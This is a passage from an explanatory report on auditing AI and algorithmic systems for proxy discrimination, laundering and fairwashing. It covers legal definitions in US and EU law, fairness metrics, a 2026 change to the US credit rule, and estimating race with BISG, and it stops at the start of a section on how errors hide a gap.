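# Testing AI systems for discrimination hidden behind proxy variables and algorithmic laundering

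## What proxy discrimination and algorithmic laundering are

Proxy discrimination means treating a group worse by using data that stand in for membership in that group. The usual example comes from lending. US law forbids banks from basing loan decisions on race, so a bank deletes race from its records and trains a model on the remaining data, including postcodes. Postcode predicts repayment, partly because it correlates with wealth and income, but it also correlates with race. The bank ends up refusing Black and Latino applicants more often than others. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025), a legal philosophy paper, calls this "unintentional redlining", after the older practice of refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. It can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, and an inspector will not find race in the model's list of inputs.

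A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcodes and surnames are common examples. Hellman gives the example of a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, and Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, that of paternity leave, which a promotion algorithm might count against the men who take it. This definition is deliberately broad. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, finds it "far from obvious" what makes something a racial proxy, and authors disagree on whether proxy discrimination requires intent, a causal link or only a correlation.

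Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguished an input's proxy capacity from its proxy use, and Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, built a legal framework on that distinction. Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from the input, and proxy use is the input's influence on the model's output. A photograph of a face has high capacity for skin colour, but a system that processes such photographs need not disadvantage anyone by skin colour. Tschantz warns that so many features have at least some capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many of them as suspect.

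A proxy can be simple, meaning a single input, or complex, meaning a set of inputs that reveal the group only together. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about an applicant's sex once the school has plenty of female graduates, but an applicant who attended and is old enough to have left before the change is a man. In an extreme case, two yes/no inputs always match in group A and always differ in group B, with "yes" and "no" equally common for each input in both groups. Either input alone then carries no information about the group, but the two together always identify it, so a reviewer who checks inputs one by one would pass them both.

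A proxy can also identify only part of a group. Nearly everyone who went to Wellesley is a woman, for example, but most women did not go there. Sharma (2026) argues in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the online lender Upstart, that one revealing value of an input is enough for a flexible model to treat a subgroup differently, even if the input carries little information about the group as a whole.

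### Why deleting the attribute leaves the information behind

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model is called fairness through blindness, or unawareness. It fails because training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If the groups differ in those outcomes, for whatever reason, an input that correlates with the group can improve the fit, and the training procedure gives it weight. Weerts and colleagues state more generally that where the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model reproduces the association. Banning the correlated input helps little. Hellman explains that without postcodes, training will find other features that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well, and banning those will lead to still others.

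Computer scientists use the term "redundant encodings" for data that reveal group membership in more than one place. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, cites research from 2009 that accurately predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friendships. When a lender uses a language model, the association between a proxy and a group can come from outside the lender's own data. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports an experiment in which five language models set interest rates for simulated loan applicants. Large gaps in the average rate remained when the experimenters replaced each applicant's stated race with an indirect cue, such as their university, and gave the models only a credit score besides. The models had presumably learned the link between university and race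 from their training text.

Removing a protected attribute works better when its proxies are removed too. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines race-blind charging, in which prosecutors read police reports with the racial cues blacked out. California's rules require the removal of people's names and explicit mentions of race, ethnicity or skin tone. The study compared predictions of the arrestee's race from the full report with predictions from the redacted version. Redaction removed much of the racial information, especially from reports that had clearly indicated race. The kept text allowed predictions nearly as weak as the guess a prosecutor could make anyway. A police narrative probably conveys race through a few channels that an editor can list, but a lender with thousands of variables has no such list.

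Excluding protected traits from a model can also cause harm. Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination*, simulated loan pricing on real mortgage data and found that restricting the inputs can have little effect on disparity, and can even widen the price gap. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) conducted a rare audit of a real lender with access to all its inputs. They examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019, priced by a model that excluded race and gender. If the lender had judged risk correctly, loans to each group should have earned about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year against 8.3% for men, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so the error favoured Black borrowers.

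The lender did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model, one that excludes race and gender, on the same inputs. The model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but fair lending law forbids lenders from doing that. A blind model can therefore misjudge a group's risk in either direction, and a tester cannot infer the direction from the group's history.

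### Three routes by which a proxy enters

Someone can choose a proxy on purpose, a model can learn one during training, or the outcome that the model is meant to predict can introduce one.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) note that proxy discrimination historically meant a firm deliberately using something like zip codes to exclude a protected class. Richer data let firms choose proxies that are more precise and harder to detect. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of the US retailer Target, which reportedly built a pregnancy score from purchases of about 25 products. Target used the score for marketing, but an employer with a similar score could turn away pregnant applicants without asking whether they were pregnant. People also choose proxies to help a group. Fagan describes a university admissions committee that ignores race and weighs zip code, high school and parental income to increase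 diversity.

Training can also produce the same result unintentionally. Prince and Schwarcz argue that intent is unnecessary wherever membership in the protected class predicts what the firm wants to know. One of their examples, which Hellman retells, is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information. Its model takes as an input whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease. The model gives weight to group membership because it indicates genetic risk and so predicts claims. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) says that accidental proxy discrimination is probably more common than the deliberate kind. Counting cases of each would be hard because outsiders can't tell a well-hidden choice from an accident.

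Discrimination that enters through the outcome a model predicts is the easiest kind to overlook, because every input may be defensible. Developers who want to predict who will be "a good employee" have to choose something measurable to stand in for that quality. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that chooses "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and missed trains will count against them even when they do the job better than their colleagues. A British medical school made a related mistake in the 1980s, when it used files from earlier years to build a program for sorting applications. The program marked down women and applicants with an immigrant background, apparently because the human selectors had done so.

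Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Police records are a common source. If officers stop one ethnic group more often, its members will have more recorded offences for the same conduct, and a model that predicts recorded offences will rate them as more dangerous. Checking the model's accuracy against those records will not reveal this bias, because the records are biased too.

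### Laundering and fairwashing

A prejudiced decision-maker can make deliberate discrimination look accidental. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, a law review article about hiring, Ajunwa (2020) coined the term "data-laundering" for using data to disguise intentional discrimination. She builds on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who had described the same practice as masking. For instance, an employer might knowingly train a screening tool on incomplete or inaccurate records, so that the rejections seem to result from a flaw in the data for which nobody is to blame.

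Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, put responsibility at the centre instead. Their opening example has no computer in it. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a field of study and has the power to do it, but she would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it. So she hands the question to a committee whose members she knows to be against the field, and when the complaints come she points to the committee. On the definition that Rubel and colleagues draw from this, a person or organisation launders its agency when it

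1. is morally responsible for some domain,
2. gives another process, person or body a causal part in what happens there,
3. presents that process or body as neutral, reliable or otherwise trustworthy,
4. thereby obscures its own causal part, and
5. so fails to account properly for the result.

Delegation becomes laundering when the account of the decision is missing. A chair who appoints the same committee because she believes in shared government is not laundering, even if she can foresee the vote. Rubel and colleagues apply the test to the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based on scores from a system called EVAAS. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of students' progress, but it gave the dismissed teachers no sound answer about how much of that progress each of them had caused. The Wisconsin Supreme Court fares better under the test for its ruling in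 the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a computed risk score. The court ruled that judges must support any such score with independent factors, which left the responsibility with the judge.

The two ideas overlap only partly. Ajunwa's term requires an intention to discriminate, while agency laundering requires no discrimination at all, and Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can do it inadvertently. "Algorithmic laundering" has no settled definition. This report uses it to mean passing a discriminatory choice through data or a model so that the result looks neutral and nobody appears responsible. Test results can establish the discrimination, but a tester who alleges laundering also needs documents and interviews, because laundering depends on who chose the data, the inputs and the target, and on how they explained themselves afterwards.

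Fairwashing, a related term, means presenting an unfair system as fair through selected evidence or misleading explanations. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) introduced the term for misleading explanations. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for a short list of rules that closely imitates an opaque model and scores well on a fairness measure. The model's owner can then present that list to the public as the explanation of the model, even though the model is less fair. Later work uses the term more broadly. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), for example, applies it to a model that appears fair only during audits.

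In this report, a "proxy attack" is a test in which the tester submits an input that signals group membership only through proxies, to see whether the system's decision changes. The phrase could also describe an organisation's trick of showing the auditor a stand-in model while using a different one for customers, which *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) calls a "model switching attack".

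### The basic fairness metrics

Most fairness metrics compare rates between groups, and one table is enough to define them. Suppose the bank lends in two areas, North and South, and its model amounts to a single rule: approve everyone from North and refuse everyone from South. A thousand people from each of two groups apply. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (North), would repay | 720 | 450 |
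| Approved (North), would default | 80 | 50 |
| Refused (South), would repay | 80 | 200 |
| Refused (South), would default | 120 | 300 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Postcode has some proxy capacity here because Group B makes up half of all applicants but 71% of those who live in South (500 of 700).

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, here 80% for A and 50% for B. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.625, which is well below the common warning threshold of 0.8. Lenders call this the adverse impact ratio. Coots and colleagues caution that a low ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this bank is far from meeting it.

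The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the bank approves. It is 720 out of 800 (90%) for A and 450 out of 650 (69%) for B. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the bank approves. It is 80 out of 200 (40%) for A and 50 out of 350 (14%) for B. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, and here neither does. In practice, a bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a tester has to estimate those outcomes.

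A rule is calibrated if its predictions mean the same thing for each group. In both A and B, 90% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants would repay. The rule is therefore perfectly calibrated, although it turns away 31% of the reliable payers in B and only 10% of those in A. A bank that published only its calibration figures would appear to treat the groups equally. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports the statisticians' result that when the underlying rates differ between groups (here 80% and 65% would repay), a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates unless prediction is perfect.

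### The order of steps in a test

A tester works in roughly this order, because most steps need the results of earlier ones.

1. Decide which decision, which protected attribute and which uses of a proxy are at issue, and choose the metrics before seeing any results. The bank above passes or fails depending on that choice.
2. Establish who belongs to which group. The organisation has often deleted or never collected this information, and every rate in the table depends on it.
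3. Search the inputs for proxies, singly and in combination, and find out which of them the model uses.
4. Compute the metrics, and check whether the recorded outcomes behind them deserve trust.
5. Run paired tests, which compare the outcomes of two applications alike in everything but one cue of group membership. Proxy attacks belong here too.
6. Run red-team tests, which search deliberately for inputs or conditions under which the system behaves badly.
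7. Compare the reasons that the system or its owner gives with what actually moves the decisions.
8. Ask who supplied the model, the data and the records, and what they could have held back. Then report the findings together with the detection floor, the smallest difference between groups that the test could reliably have found.

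## Deciding which uses of a proxy count as discrimination

Suppose a lender's model gives better scores to applicants with long credit histories. Young adults have had little time to build one, so the lender refuses them more often than it refuses older people. Age is a protected characteristic under US credit law. A tester has to choose a definition of discrimination before testing the model, because the same results can count as discrimination under one definition but not under another.

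The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the question of what kind of link to a protected attribute makes an input a proxy in a sense that matters. Hellman borrows the term to distinguish this question from the practical problem of stopping a model from finding proxies. Most of the many proposed answers are statistical, causal, explanatory or intentional. These labels are not standard. Hellman classes the explanatory definition as "statistical" and mentions that others use "explanatory" for accounts based on a history of injustice.

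### Four definitions applied to one credit model

Under the statistical definition, an input is a proxy if it predicts group membership. Length of credit history qualifies as a proxy for age, since someone with a 20-year history is very unlikely to be 25. A short history is weaker evidence of youth, because recent immigrants and people who have always paid cash also have short histories. This definition is attractive because a tester can apply it using only data, without explaining why the correlation exists or what the lender was thinking, and because a refused applicant is equally badly off whatever the explanation.

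A statistical definition counts too many inputs as proxies. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result predicts race, but it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Whether an input counts as a proxy also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the US, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. In the same example, a company markets a hiring tool worldwide, but most of its users are in Atlanta. A tester who adopts a statistical definition therefore has to name the population, normally the people who actually apply. The tester should also require that the model gives the input real weight.

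The causal definition requires that group membership influence the decision through the input. Credit history qualifies again because getting older lengthens a person's history, which raises the score. This definition stays close to the ordinary meaning of treating someone worse because of their age, and it excludes correlations that group membership doesn't cause. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that scores the vocabulary of application letters. They assume that education widens people's vocabulary and also weakens religious belief. The model will then favour non-religious applicants, although religion has no causal effect on the result, so vocabulary is a proxy for religion under a statistical definition but not under the causal one.

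The drawback is that the tester needs a defensible account of what causes what, which data alone rarely provide. The tester also has to decide what to hold fixed. In another of their examples, a model ranks applicants for a software job by years of programming experience and almost ignores their degree subject. Changing only the subject on an application barely moves the score. But computer science students write programs during their degree, so an applicant who had studied it instead of another subject would have had more experience and a higher score. To see the subject's full effect, the tester has to change the experience along with it. The same choice arises with credit history. A longer history usually comes with more accounts and more chances to have missed a payment, so the full effect of age on the score could be smaller than the weight on history length suggests.

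Under Prince and Schwarcz's explanatory definition, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it predicts the group. It is no longer obvious whether credit history qualifies. Suppose two applicants are both 45, but one has 20 years of credit history and the other has two. If applicants with the longer history repay more reliably, history length carries information beyond age and is not a proxy. If both kinds of applicant default equally often, history length is useful to the model only because it predicts age, so it is a proxy. A tester can distinguish the two cases by adding age to the model and checking whether history length loses its weight.

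Fagan describes an extreme case in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*. A bank's model predicts default from two inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and each explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all of the variation and the other two inputs lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only as proxies for divorce.

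This definition usefully catches a model doing indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly, but it misses some cases that many people would want to include. Hellman points out that it does not cover unintentional redlining, because a postcode would still predict repayment among people of the same race. The word "only" also matters a good deal. Hellman's summary of Prince and Schwarcz includes it, but in a passage that Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz require that the input's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its effect on the group. Most real inputs probably lie in between. If adding age cut the weight on history length by 60%, history length would be a proxy under "in part" but not under "only", so the tester should set that threshold in advance as well.

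Hellman also discusses a historical account, which she once proposed and later criticised. On this account, an input is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the group. Credit history would then not be a proxy for age, since no injustice explains why young people have had less time to borrow. But the same input in the same model might well be a proxy for race, if past exclusion from lending helps explain who has a long credit history today.

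Under the intentional definition, an input is a proxy only if somebody chose it to reach the group. The lender's model passes unless someone picked history length to keep young people out. US constitutional law also requires intent. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court would treat the law as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it. Defenders can say that this definition reserves a serious accusation for people who deserve it. But as Hellman notes, almost no input to a machine learning model would count as a proxy under it. A training procedure has no intentions, and people rarely instruct one to exclude a group.

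Hellman thinks examples like these can't settle which definition is right, because each definition matches a way people use the word "proxy". She argues that the useful question is whether to treat the input as if it were the protected attribute, which depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects that attribute. She imagines an employer, Jack, who consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously rates Jamal below Jane because Jamal is black. If discriminating means taking race as one's reason, Jack has not discriminated, and an algorithm can't do so unless a person tells it to. Hellman instead holds that people discriminate when race causes the worse treatment, so Jack has discriminated and an algorithm can too. She adds that the law protects race and sex because unequal treatment on those grounds is more likely to demean people. By that standard, a short credit history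 is probably not a proxy for age in the relevant sense, since refusing a loan over it hardly expresses contempt for the young.

Tschantz is more sceptical that proxy discrimination can be defined, and finds no set of conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient. He holds that the charge becomes more justified as more of the proposed conditions hold and as they hold more strongly. He thinks an attempt to define and eliminate proxy discrimination precisely would either narrow the term artificially or forbid almost all classification. Testers therefore have good reason to report the components separately: how well the input predicts the group, how much it affects the decision, how much predictive value it keeps once the group is known, and what evidence exists about who included it and why. Readers who prefer another definition can then still use the results. Testers have less freedom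 when the test has a legal purpose, because the law supplies the definition.

### US law after the 2026 credit rule

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim: disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A few years later Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Its implementing rules, Regulation B, contained an "effects test" from 1977 onwards. Under that test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group.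 The lender could defend the practice on the grounds that it met a legitimate business need which less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, has removed the effects test from its credit regulation and adopted the intentional definition. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. Under its new comment 6(a)-2, the Act prohibits neutral criteria only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics.

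Because the comment includes the word "advantaging," it also covers a lender that picks a neutral criterion to help a group. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi with almost identical wording. It warned universities and other recipients of federal funds against criteria such as geographic targeting.

Age differs from race and sex, which a scoring system may not use as variables at all. The revised rule still allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as a predictor, provided that it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender with such a system can openly score young applicants lower, so a tester who proved that the length of a credit history stands in for youth would have found a lawful practice.

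The CFPB gives mainly textual reasons for the change. Where the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims, it has looked for statutory language about an action's effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law or "otherwise make unavailable" in housing law. ECOA contains no such phrase, and earlier regulators had relied on the legislative history alone. The CFPB also worries that fear of liability deters innovation and leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which it thinks may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

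Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change. Some of the critics' arguments are legal. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA also bases punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which seems to presuppose that some violations are unintentional. The strongest parallel is probably the section of the Fair Housing Act on property transactions. Like ECOA, it has no language about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it to allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that this section appears alongside an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section did not allow such claims, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. On damages, it replies that violations can be more or less intentional.

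Critics also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that a neutral policy can still break the law if it is a proxy or a pretext for discrimination. That protects applicants from a lender who hides deliberate discrimination, but not from a proxy that a model has learned by itself.

Industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone are not enough to prove intent, but it declined and left the matter to the courts. Fagan cites a Supreme Court remark from another case that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". The Court meant that some criteria are so irrational to target that one can readily presume an intent to disfavour the group. For a tester, the nearest equivalent is an input that predicts group membership very well and the lawful outcome hardly at all. Finding such an input gives investigators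 a reason to ask who added it.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In one, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs, two of them fair-lending consultancies, sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB broke the law on rulemaking procedure. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also contest the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. The judge's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, appeals are likely, possibly up to the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well" side with the CFPB.

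The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A tester working on US credit in December 2026 should therefore apply the intentional standard, but it would be sensible to keep the data for an effects test in case a court restores that test.

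Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). An agency's decision not to enforce a statute doesn't change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that Act covers mortgages as well as sales and rentals. The Act does not list age, so a mortgage applicant could not use it to challenge history length as a proxy for age, but could use it if the same input disadvantaged Black borrowers more. Employment law also allows disparate-impact claims, including claims about age.

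As Tschantz described it in 2022, the federal employment regulator's policy is to bring a case only if the disparity appears in the overall result of a selection process, but private plaintiffs can challenge a single component even if later stages remove the disparity. A tester who records selection rates both at each stage and at the end will have rates relevant to either kind of case.

State and city rules add duties. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit and publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio and does not require a search for proxies. Colorado passed a broader law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024 but postponed its effective date in 2025, so a tester there should confirm which version applies.

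### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law makes a similar distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination, but draws the line in a different place. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that nothing else can keep passengers safe. A court generally would not consider that argument in a case of direct discrimination, because the law allows only very limited justifications for it.

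It would be natural to assume that a model which never sees the protected characteristic can discriminate only indirectly. Weerts and colleagues argue that this is wrong in Europe, because direct discrimination there requires no intent. They build on *Dekker*, a case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex. By their test, a model discriminates directly if

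1. it contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic (proxy capacity), and
2. it applies that criterion so that someone is treated less favourably (proxy use).

Everyone who is pregnant counts as a woman for the purposes of *Dekker*, but most women are not pregnant at any given time. The case therefore suggests that using a criterion can be direct discrimination even if it doesn't pick out the whole group, as long as it picks out hardly anyone else. Early attendance at the former boys' school would qualify for the same reason. Postcodes would usually fail this test, and so would a short credit history as a sign of youth, because many older people have one. Those inputs would more naturally lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, and the organisation may then try to justify using them.

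Age is an awkward example in EU law because the equality directives forbid age discrimination at work but not in lending. Unusually, member states can also allow employers to justify even direct discrimination based on age.

Weerts and colleagues offer their argument as a proposal for litigants and acknowledge its limits. The Court of Justice has approached such criteria intuitively and sometimes inconsistently. European law also recognises direct discrimination that arises from a decision-maker's conscious or subconscious mental processes, and nobody has a clear way to apply that to a machine. A model that passes their test could therefore still discriminate directly. They recommend the test as a source of "red flags", and a tester should not use it to certify a model. The EU's AI Act will add duties for the makers and users of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. Until they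 apply, a tester in Europe must base a finding mainly on equality law.

### Business justification and the search for alternatives

In a disparate-impact or indirect discrimination case, an organisation can respond to evidence of a gap between groups by arguing that the practice serves a legitimate need. The old commentary to Regulation B gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. Such a rule may exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if income had a demonstrable relationship with creditworthiness.

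A trained model almost always passes that test, because training selects whatever predicts the outcome. One scholar whom Tschantz quotes calls it "tautological" to ask whether such a model is related to the job. The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would therefore require an employer whose model has a disparate impact to explain why the model's scores track job performance. If the employer can't, they would have the law treat the model as if it used the protected attribute. Under this standard, employers would have trouble defending complex models, even harmless ones, because they often can't give such an explanation.

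If nearly every model has a business justification, the outcome of a case tends to depend on whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way to serve the same need with a smaller gap. Fagan builds his proposal on this comparison. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses postcodes, the lender should use the other. In his divorce example, a statistician discovers that a record of military service predicts default as well as the surname and joint-account inputs do and is unrelated to marital status. Fagan admits that such a discovery is improbable. If marital status fully explains default, anything that predicts default equally well will probably correlate with marital status too.

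More often the alternative will look slightly worse. In an invented example, the lender's present model approves 75% of applicants over 30 and 50% of those under 30, an impact ratio of 0.67. A tester builds a second model that replaces history length with a record of rent payments. It approves 74% of the older group and 60% of the younger, which raises the ratio to 0.81, but the default rate among borrowers rises from 4.0% to 4.1%. Strictly, the alternative serves the lender's need less well, because it leads to ten more defaults per 10,000 loans. But chance alone typically moves a 4% default rate by about 0.2 percentage points from one sample of 10,000 loans to the next, so the tester can't be sure that the second model is worse.

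For such cases, Fagan proposes a cap on proxy power, meaning how strongly a model's inputs may stand in for a protected attribute. He reasons that small losses in accuracy very likely come from differences in measurement technique, and that a fixed limit settles them more cheaply than litigation. Lawmakers would set the caps over time, as courts and developers learn more about the proxy power of particular variables. A cap would give testers a clear limit to test against, but a model could satisfy it and still leave the protected group worse off, because removing inputs can widen a price gap, as the simulation in *Big Data and Discrimination* found. Testers should therefore report the gap in outcomes next to any measure of proxy power.

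Fagan would leave the burden of searching with plaintiffs, provided that they get access to testing data. The lender has the data and knows the model, but he doubts that anyone could trust it to carry out a costly search for evidence against itself. Without access to testing data, his proposal gives plaintiffs very little, because they would have to outperform a model that they cannot run.

In the US, the 2026 credit rule has created legal uncertainty about searching for alternative models. A lender that replaces its model to approve more members of one group might appear to be choosing criteria with the intent of "advantaging" that group. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep evaluating the demographic effects of their policies, partly because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation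 and that it has no authority over those other laws. A tester who plans to build alternative models for a US lender should get legal advice before starting.

The table matches the main legal theories with the tests that can support them.

| Legal theory | What a claimant must show | Which test supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment, open use of the attribute | The protected attribute itself changed the decision | Inspection of the inputs; paired tests that change only the attribute |
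| US disparate treatment through a proxy (the standard in Regulation B since July 2026) | A neutral criterion functions as a proxy, and someone designed or applied it to help or harm the group | A search for proxies and a measure of their weight; documents and interviews for the intent |
| US disparate impact (housing, employment, some state laws) | A practice causes a gap between groups, and either no business need justifies it or a less discriminatory alternative exists | Selection rates and impact ratios; a check that the model predicts a legitimate outcome; a comparison with alternative models |
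| EU direct discrimination through an inextricably linked proxy | The criterion picks out the group, and its use leads to less favourable treatment | Tests of how well inputs, alone and combined, identify the group; changes to those inputs to see whether the decision changes |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it as proportionate | Comparison of outcomes between groups; evidence on the aim and on less harmful ways to reach it |

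## Establishing who belongs to which group

To compute a lender's impact ratio for race, a tester has to know each applicant's race, and the lender usually can't supply that information. US law lets mortgage lenders record race but generally bars other lenders from collecting it (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Health insurers lack data on race for most members, because collecting it is expensive and many people are reluctant to reveal it. The tester can ask people their race, match them to official records, work through a trusted third party, or estimate race from names and addresses.

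### Asking people and using existing records

Researchers judge the other methods against what people report about themselves. US lenders outside the mortgage market may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if the answer is used only to check compliance and can't affect the decision, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). But not everyone replies, which can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, and everyone it approved answers a survey but only half of those it refused do. The approval rates among people who answered are 89% and 75%, so a gap of 20 points appears as 14.

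Some official records, such as the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, already combine names with self-reported race. A tester can match applicants to these files without asking them their race. These files leave out people who aren't registered to vote, including all immigrants without citizenship, and a lender may well treat those people differently from registered voters.

A trusted third party can hold the group data and keep it from the lender. The lender sends its decisions to the third party, which matches them to its records and returns only the approval rate for each group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) consider this more transparent and statistically reliable than estimation in many cases. This approach requires an institution that has the data and that both the lender and its applicants trust.

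### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

When none of these options is available, US testers usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The CFPB used it to support a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. The steps below use an invented applicant and, for simplicity, only two groups.

1. Look up the surname in the census tables. Of the people with this surname, 60% are Black and 40% are white.
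2. Look up what share of each group's national population lives in the applicant's district. It is 0.02% of the Black population and 0.06% of the white population.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.60 × 0.0002 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.40 × 0.0006 = 0.00024 for white.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 0.00036. The applicant is Black with a probability of one third and white with a probability of two thirds.

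Step 2 is easy to get wrong because it uses the share of each group that lives in the district, not the district's racial make-up. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the district has 8,000 Black and 120,000 white residents, which makes it about 6% Black. Using that 6% in step 3 would give a probability of 9% instead of 33%. The surname figures already account for the larger white population, so using the district's make-up would count it twice.

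BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is only roughly true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. Broad racial categories also weaken the assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. The census tables omit surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, so estimates for people with these surnames rely on address alone. A variant called BIFSG adds first names.

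Few other countries publish such tables, and the US ones don't cover religion. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. A list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black, so the method also uses data on where each group lives to turn the lists into probabilities. The paper tests the method on US voters and on religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry.

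### How errors hide a gap

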